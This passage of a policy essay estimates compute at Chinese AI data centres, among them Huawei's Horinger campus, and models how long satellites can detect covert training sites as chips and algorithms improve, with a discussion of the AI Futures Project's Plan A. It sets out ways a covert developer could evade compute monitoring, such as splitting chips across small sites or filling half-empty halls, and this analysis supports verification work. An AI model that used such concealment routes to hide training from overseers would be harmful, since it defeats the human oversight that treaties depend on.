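Working out which buildings held AI chips was harder. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, and one has no visible cooling equipment. The west and south zones have four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, and so need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone. Their cooling model gave an estimate of 286 MW of IT power for the four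 buildings in the west and south zones.

They next looked for signs that the buildings were running. Three of the four showed such signs by August 2026. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another sign was cars outside one building. In other images, some fans had coloured ghosts, which appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment while the fans are turning. For the fourth building, a local government notice from September recorded a "completion acceptance filing", and Epoch AI allowed three more months to install the servers.

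Images couldn't show how full the buildings were, so Epoch AI multiplied their capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That reduces 286 MW to about 217 MW, of which 170 MW was already running. If Huawei's AI halls are fuller than the area's average, the estimate is too low.

The researchers also had to infer which chips the campus used. They assumed that Huawei installed the chips it had been selling four months before each building opened, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that the campus would have used 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which is plausible but doesn't confirm the estimate.

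The interval is wide, but analysts can still use it to answer some treaty questions. At the low end, the site could complete 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so it could break a ban at 10²⁶ even if the estimate is far too high. At the high end, it could complete 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time and would need almost seven months to reach 10²⁷.

The comparison with Colossus 2 became outdated within weeks. The 7% figure matches an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 1.11 million H100-equivalents for that site. With the current estimate of 1.475 million, Horinger has about 5.5% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when one more building should open. According to an unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have 50 buildings.

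Only two other Chinese sites, VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's site in Wuhu, seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab but marks both as speculative. VNET has said the campus is designed for large language models and handles requests related to training.

In June Epoch AI put Alibaba's site at Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By mid-July Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gave 32,000, with 169 MW of IT power. It now assumes that the chips are H20s, a slow type that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. A monitor who measured the building's power correctly could still be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of four if they assumed the wrong chip.

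### Plans for 39 data centres in official documents

China publishes more than its reputation for secrecy suggests. In 2025 Bloomberg used official documents to trace plans for 39 data centres that would use about 115,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which American rules then barred from sale to China. One centre was to have 80,500 of them, according to Tom's Hardware. With that many chips, the centre could complete a training run of 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

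The documents showed what was planned and where, but they didn't prove that anyone had the chips. Tom's Hardware treated the large cluster as one that might never be built, and noted that Chinese companies tend not to disclose their AI clusters' specifications. Local officials were offering investors discounts, so a company had reason to make its plans sound impressive.

Official capacity figures can also be ambiguous. Government statements cited by Bloomberg put an existing data centre in Xinjiang at 24,000 petaFLOPS (24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), supposedly equal to 12,000 H100s. That conversion is correct if the figure refers to 8-bit numbers, but if it refers to 16-bit numbers, the capacity would equal 24,000 H100s.

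The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can find large Chinese projects remotely, but weaker evidence that they could detect covert training. Using these chips was legal in China, and the planners had no reason to keep them out of the paperwork. A government hiding a project from a treaty partner would not publish a tender or hold a ceremony.

For now, China publicises many of its largest projects. The state-run Global Times celebrated the August 2026 opening of Envision's campus in Ulanqab, which has a planned capacity of 2 GW, in *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of about 1 GW in the same city, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, although the company hasn't confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia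 data centre*. Developers intend to build nearly 90 data centres in Ulanqab, according to China Money Network's *China’s Data Center Boom* (2026), so one more would be easy to overlook there.

Data centres vary more in appearance than American examples suggest. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in the hills of Guizhou that resembles a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge. Huawei wasn't hiding it, and visitors can hear it humming, but a program trained on flat white data halls in Ohio might well fail to recognise it.

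### How much computing China has

Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues, who attribute this partly to ownership. ByteDance, the biggest tenant, occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity but publishes no accounts like those American listed companies must file, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Everlyn and colleagues built their own estimate of over 24 GW from more than 1,000 facilities. It is probably the best public estimate, but they sell the underlying data, so outsiders can't easily check it.

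Estimates of AI computing vary less, though still by a lot. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025, equal to about 790,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOPS, or just over a million H100s, by the end of that year. Epoch AI's estimate that 10% of the world's AI computing capacity ended up in China implies about 2 million. The definitions may differ, and official statistics might leave out smuggled chips. But the gap of about a million H100-equivalents between the IDC and Epoch AI figures could fill ten sites of 100,000 each.

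Comparisons with the United States are just as unsettled. Tao cites Epoch AI figures that imply an American lead of about five to one, and a RAND assessment that the lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as ten to one.

These disagreements make it hard to detect a hidden site by subtracting known sites from China's total capacity. A 100 MW site is only about 0.4% of 24 GW, and nobody knows the total nearly that precisely. The monitor has to find the building itself or track the chips.

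Speed is one of two features of the Chinese industry that make the building harder to find. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, helped by modular designs and plentiful power. That may be the best case, since Epoch AI estimates that buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, and some at the VNET campus are on a similar schedule.

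The second is empty space. Vacancy rates are high because much of the industry grew up renting small amounts of space to many customers. A covert developer could move chips into an existing hall instead of building one. Most older halls lack the power and cooling for modern AI servers, so the developer would have to add equipment, which analysts might notice by comparing images of the roof over time. A developer willing to spread the chips thinly through a large, half-empty hall might not need to add any.

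### Monitoring by a rival and by the host

A government can order people in its own territory to answer questions about data centres, but it has to work out the same facts about a rival's data centres from what it can see, buy or steal.

| Question | Host government | Rival government |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large sites? | Permits, land records and grid connections | Satellites, published documents and spies |
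| How much power does each one use? | Meter readings from the utility | Estimates from cooling equipment |
| Which chips are inside? | Purchase records and inspections | Export licences, if it controls the supply, or inference |
| Who uses the chips? | Contracts and customer records | Announcements, leaks and informants |

A host government has the greatest advantage over outside observers on questions that are hardest to answer from satellite images, such as who uses a data centre. In China, state-owned telecoms companies own about a third of data-centre capacity, and ByteDance rents nearly all of its capacity from landlords whom Beijing could question. Chinese officials could probably find out within days who uses the VNET campus, while Epoch AI can only guess. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of China's computing power, but doesn't know whether it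 does.

Under a treaty, though, the host government may be the one cheating. Beijing's access to meters and contracts would help protect the United States against a Chinese company that broke the rules without permission, but not against a secret state project. China would have the same problem if an American agency approved a covert run. Rivals still need satellites, even when the host has far better records, because each government would want evidence that the other couldn't alter.

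America's greater openness also means that China could monitor American construction more easily than the United States could monitor China's. Analysts in Beijing can read Texan permits, American company filings and local newspapers. Analysts in Washington have Chinese tenders, ceremonies and official notices, which reveal a lot about projects that officials want to advertise but little about others. The United States can partly compensate through its control over advanced chips, but that is less useful for sites like Horinger, which run on Huawei chips.

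The US may have more leverage over data centres in the Gulf than the countries that host them. The UAE controls the land, the power and access to the buildings, but the US licenses the chips, can set conditions on their use, and has shown that it can get American companies to withhold images of the region. If an American company covertly trained a model in Abu Dhabi with US approval, a Chinese monitor would have to rely mainly on China's own satellites and informants.

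## Estimating how long detection stays feasible

A monitor in 2030 will probably be able to see the site of that year's largest training run, but may struggle to find a site that could repeat the largest run of 2026, because better chips and training methods will have shrunk the data centre needed for it.

### Record-sized runs stay visible

If the growth measured in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continues, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 9 GW, 900 times the 10 MW detection floor. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Chip efficiency has improved more slowly, so the sites have had to grow.

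In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At 0.5 kW per H100-equivalent, the figure expected at Stargate UAE, that run would need 1.25 GW. A shortage of money or electricity could stop sites from growing, but they would still be large.

Without a treaty, a secret run usually has to be about this large to be worth hiding, because a smaller one would leave the developer behind its rivals. If a treaty stops everyone at the same capability level, any model above that level gives a cheating developer an advantage. The monitor then has to look for sites able to reach a fixed capability, and the size of site needed for that shrinks every year.

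### A formula for the detection window

The detection window is the period during which a site able to train a given model is still above the detection floor. A simple estimate needs four numbers:

- M is the power needed to train the model today.
- D is the detection floor.
- a is the factor by which better methods and data cut the computing needed each year.
- h is the factor by which computing per watt grows each year.

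After t years, the site needs M ÷ (a × h)ᵗ megawatts. Setting this equal to D and solving for t gives:

t = ln(M ÷ D) ÷ ln(a × h)

Suppose that M is 300 MW, D is 10 MW, a is 3 and h is 1.5. The site has to shrink 30-fold to fall below the detection floor and shrinks 4.5-fold a year, so the window is 2.3 years. With a detection floor of 100 MW, which may be more realistic for a search without tips or permits, the window is 0.7 years. With the 10 MW floor and slower progress (a = 2 and h = 1.3), it is 3.6 years.

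A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 300 MW for 100 days, so these examples concern a model nearly as large as the biggest of 2026. Nobody knows whether a dangerous capability would take more or less computing than that.

### How fast chips use less power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing power per watt grew 34% a year, almost entirely because owners bought more efficient chips. OpenAI's fleet improved at about the same rate from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025.

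Epoch AI's projection for Google's Omaha data centre implies faster progress. The site had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW at the end of June 2026, and should have 904,000 and 395 MW in July 2028:

199,000 ÷ 237 ≈ 840 H100-equivalents per MW

904,000 ÷ 395 ≈ 2,290 H100-equivalents per MW

That is a 2.7-fold gain in about two years, or 1.6-fold a year. Comparing only the newest building at each date gives 1.9-fold, because the site average includes older chips. But most of this gain depends on buildings that Google had not started as of May 2026. Epoch AI's figures here are for 8-bit operations, so the gain could be smaller for a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers.

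A reasonable middle value for h is 1.4. A covert developer might not achieve it, since export controls and chip tracking are meant to keep new chips from such developers. The VNET site, which has mostly Huawei hardware, uses 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would start at about 520 MW instead of 300 MW.

### How fast training needs less computing

The value of *a* is far less certain. Researchers usually estimate it by finding the first model to reach some level of capability, then later models that reached it with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its main estimates and gets a very wide range of results. Figures for training compute are scarce, so a few unusual models can distort the estimate. For example, if one model matched another a month later with a fifth of the compute, the method would give a yearly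 improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

Most estimates are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the computing needed halves about every eight months, which puts *a* at about 2.8. Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 from the falling price of using models, which is a poor guide to *a* because a company can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 from training compute and the length of the tasks that models can complete.

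Two newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho includes post-training, the later stage that improves a model's reasoning and behaviour, which most other estimates leave out or only partly capture. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares training compute with scores on a combined index of benchmarks. The weighted average is about 60, but the author expects the true value to be nearer 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

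The higher figures may mislead partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities with about 3% of the computing. A covert developer can use distillation only if it has access to a stronger model. If a treaty stopped everyone before a dangerous capability existed, there would be no model to copy it from, and reaching the capability for the first time would take more computing than copying it.

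The gain from new methods also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older model design, the LSTM, with a modern transformer. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Two changes that work better at large scale could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, a hidden project that trains small models would gain less from new methods than a large company does. Ho calculates from the paper's results that *a* would be only 2.2 at 10²³ FLOP. This figure is an extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper mostly leaves out gains from better data.

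AI itself may be raising the rate. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, wrote in July that there were many credible claims that AI had begun to speed up algorithmic progress, but it was hard to tell by how much. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If software progress doubled in speed everywhere, an a of 3 would become 9, because each year would bring two years of improvements.

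### What the current estimates imply

The table puts these values into the formula, with M at 300 MW and h at 1.4.

| Estimate of yearly progress | a | Window with a 10 MW floor | Window with a 100 MW floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's calculation from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 36 months | 12 months |
| Epoch AI's eight-month halving | 2.8 | 30 months | 10 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 26 months | 8 months |
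| Amodei's guess | 4 | 24 months | 8 months |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 15 months | 5 months |
| MIRI author's expectation | 20 | 12 months | 4 months |
| MIRI's weighted average | 60 | 9 months | 3 months |

Even at the slowest rate, the window is only three years, so a site able to repeat a run from the end of 2026 would need less than 10 MW by the end of 2029. At Ho's best guess, that would happen in the spring of 2028. The result depends much more on a than on h. Raising h from 1.4 to Omaha's 1.6 shortens the window by less than a month at Ho's rate and by about four months at the slowest.

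The window also depends on the site's starting size. If the dangerous capability takes ten times as much computing as a 10²⁷ FLOP run, the window is 20 months longer at the eight-month halving rate and about 10 months longer at Ho's. If the developer trains for nine months in 8-bit arithmetic, the site starts at about 56 MW, and the window shrinks to 15 months at the eight-month halving rate and eight months at Ho's. With a 100 MW detection floor, the window for a site that size has already closed.

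These figures are rough. The formula assumes that a stays constant as runs shrink, but the evidence on scale suggests it would fall, which would lengthen the window. The formula also assumes that the covert developer learns of every improvement as soon as anyone else does. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a developer working alone would probably be slower, which would also lengthen the window. Splitting the run among several sites could shorten it.

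Only better chips, not better methods, reduce the power needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. With an h of 1.4, chip improvements alone would take about ten years to bring that run down to 10 MW. A monitor could therefore enforce a ban on such runs for most of a decade, but the ban would become useless over that time because developers could reach the same capability with ever smaller, legal runs. At Ho's rate, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP within a year to keep covering equally capable models. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of enforcement.

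### Who expects detection to fade

Few researchers give a date for when detection will stop being feasible. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, doesn't give one either, but it cites estimates of *a* ranging from 3 to 60. With those values, *h* at 1.4 and a floor of 10 MW, the formula implies that detection stays feasible for between nine months and a little over two years.

Barnett is concerned with more than satellites. The paper's example of a point at which limits on computing would no longer work is a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer graphics chip. For a rough idea of when that might happen, take a site that needs only 1 kW, about enough for one H100. It would be 300,000 times smaller than the 300 MW site:

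ln(300,000) ÷ ln(3 × 1.4) ≈ 8.8 years

ln(300,000) ÷ ln(60 × 1.4) ≈ 2.8 years

The shorter figure is hard to believe because savings from new methods would have to continue at the same rate over five orders of magnitude. But the calculation shows that hardware controls could keep working for years after satellites stop finding sites.

Barnett argues that governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it, and so should act early. The paper also ranks the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could repair a weakness in chip monitoring or reconsider a refusal to allow inspections. Recovering chips that had spread widely would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible, because nobody can withdraw a method that researchers already know.

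Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues instead that distributed training undermines policies built on monitoring large data centres. If so, detection could stop being feasible even if the total computing needed does not fall.

Epoch AI is more optimistic because it considers gigawatt sites, whose cooling equipment will probably remain too big to hide. This is compatible with Barnett's argument, since in 2029 satellites could be tracking several 5 GW campuses while a 9 MW building elsewhere trains a model as capable as the best of 2026.

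### Plan A and its ten years

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed plan for keeping detection possible. The group presents it as a recommended scenario, in which the United States and China take joint control of AI development and delay the arrival of AI far more capable than humans from 2030 to 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would check on each other by sending auditors to chip factories, tracing existing chips through customer records, and moving nearly all of them to licensed data centres called whitesites, which each side could inspect. The researchers estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Satellites would still help find the largest data centres, but the plan mainly relies on knowing where the chips are.

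The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the plan assumes ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, describes two different periods. The first is how long a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need to gain a decisive advantage, which the researchers put at somewhat over a decade. The second is how long it will be until someone could train a dangerous model on hardware that a university might own. No agreement between distrustful states could work then, and the essay expects this to become pressing only within "a few decades".

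The formula suggests that detection won't stay feasible for a few decades unless the treaty slows research sharply. A university cluster with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 0.1 MW, so the 300 MW site would have to shrink 3,000-fold to draw as little power. That would take about 5.8 years at the eight-month halving rate and three years at Ho's rate. Plan A would restrict research that makes AI more efficient, so a would be lower than it is now. The size of that reduction is one of the plan's most important assumptions.

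### Whether a hidden remainder matters

Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the agreement. The 80% interval, quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of later discovery. The AI Futures Project's researchers say they disagreed among themselves about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

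One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world that has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The world total is plausible, since AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, projected 100 million by December 2027 and growth of 2.25-fold a year, which would give about 240 million by January 2029.

The covert project's share is tiny:

500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25%

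But the project could still complete a run of 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. By 2029, two years of progress in training methods, at the eight-month halving rate, would make that run as good as one of about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. A single site holding all the chips would draw 250 to 500 MW and be easy to see, but a developer could divide the chips among a few dozen smaller sites.

Whether this matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If it is meant to stop anyone from training a model beyond those of 2026, a hidden stock of this size defeats it within months. The AI Futures Project instead aims to keep a cheat from overtaking everyone else. About half of the 200 million chips in its scenario are used for AI research and development, so the monitored projects have 200 times as much computing as the hidden one. Research takes many experiments besides the final training run, so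 a project with so little computing would progress slowly.

This argument is strongest if progress depends on computing power. Plan A therefore lets the monitored companies improve their AI mainly by using more chips, and limits new algorithms. A covert project can copy an algorithm for free but would still need its own data centre. The plan also requires companies to publish their research, partly to give them less reason to invest in research.

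One critic objects that publication would give the covert project every advance, and that researchers may find a method efficient enough to produce very powerful AI on modest hardware. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the reply that there have rarely been sudden leaps to methods that need far less computing than the largest models use. That is a fair reading of the past, but it is weaker evidence about a period in which AI systems do much of the research, as they would in the scenario.

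Another critic would dismantle the chip supply chain instead, since governments are better at controlling factories than ideas. A hidden project then couldn't replace its chips, which would wear out after perhaps five years. The AI Futures Project concedes that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warns that 100,000 hidden chips could then power the largest AI project anywhere. They would give little advantage in a world that still had hundreds of millions of monitored chips.

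### Measures that lengthen the window

Governments can change three of the formula's inputs: the detection floor, the cheat's access to new chips, and the pace of software progress. The table shows how much longer each change would keep detection feasible for the 300 MW site, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Change | Window if a is 2.8 | Window if a is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 15 months |
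| Lower the detection floor from 10 MW to 1 MW | 50 months | 26 months |
| Keep newer chips from the covert developer (h = 1) | 39 months | 18 months |
| Halve the pace of software progress | 48 months | 27 months |
| All three | 11 years | 5 years |

Being able to detect data centres as small as 1 MW would keep monitoring feasible for much longer, but better cameras are unlikely to achieve this, because a data centre of that size has the same cooling equipment as a hospital. Monitoring would have to rely mainly on informants and power records.

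Halving the pace of research would extend the time that detection stays feasible by about as much. Barnett suggests that governments could register AI researchers and interview them regularly. Because few people can advance the frontier, he notes, a secret programme that recruited them might attract attention. This monitoring would fail if AI systems could do the research. Limits on computing should also slow research, because researchers need chips for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that if computing grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can do would also grow half as fast, though its model assumes that software can't improve rapidly without more chips.

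One critic of Plan A doubts that regulators could slow research by more than half, because agencies in several countries would have to judge vague complaints about each new method while companies copied the method. If the critic is right, the table's figure for research is close to the largest slowdown governments could achieve.

Chip tracking enters the formula only through h. It would keep working after satellite detection stopped being feasible, as long as training still required specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that replacing one H100 with hundreds of small consumer chips would waste much of their computing power because of delays and lack of memory.

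### Measures that cannot wait

Chip tracking has to start early. If 1% of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents escapes the count, 500,000 are missing, which is the size of Plan A's covert project. If governments wait until there are 200 million, the same 1% is 2 million. An analyst can use archived satellite images to find out when a building appeared, but no archive records where an untracked chip went. The missing chips would also become less of a threat as they wore out, so each year of delay postpones the time when the count is nearly complete.

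Equipment for monitoring known data centres also takes time to develop. Astral Codex Ten says the technology for Plan A's whitesites would take one to two years to prepare. Harack and colleagues estimated five years of serious work before states could verify rules about computing, and building chips that can certify their own work would take two to four years. Of these estimates, only the low end of the first, one year, is shorter than the 15-month window at Ho's rate. A government that started only when satellites began missing sites would have a gap of several years in which neither method worked.

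The most urgent task is to prevent the first dangerous model from being trained in secret. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, no inspector can confirm that its owner has deleted every copy, and a monitor would have to watch clusters far too small for a satellite to find.
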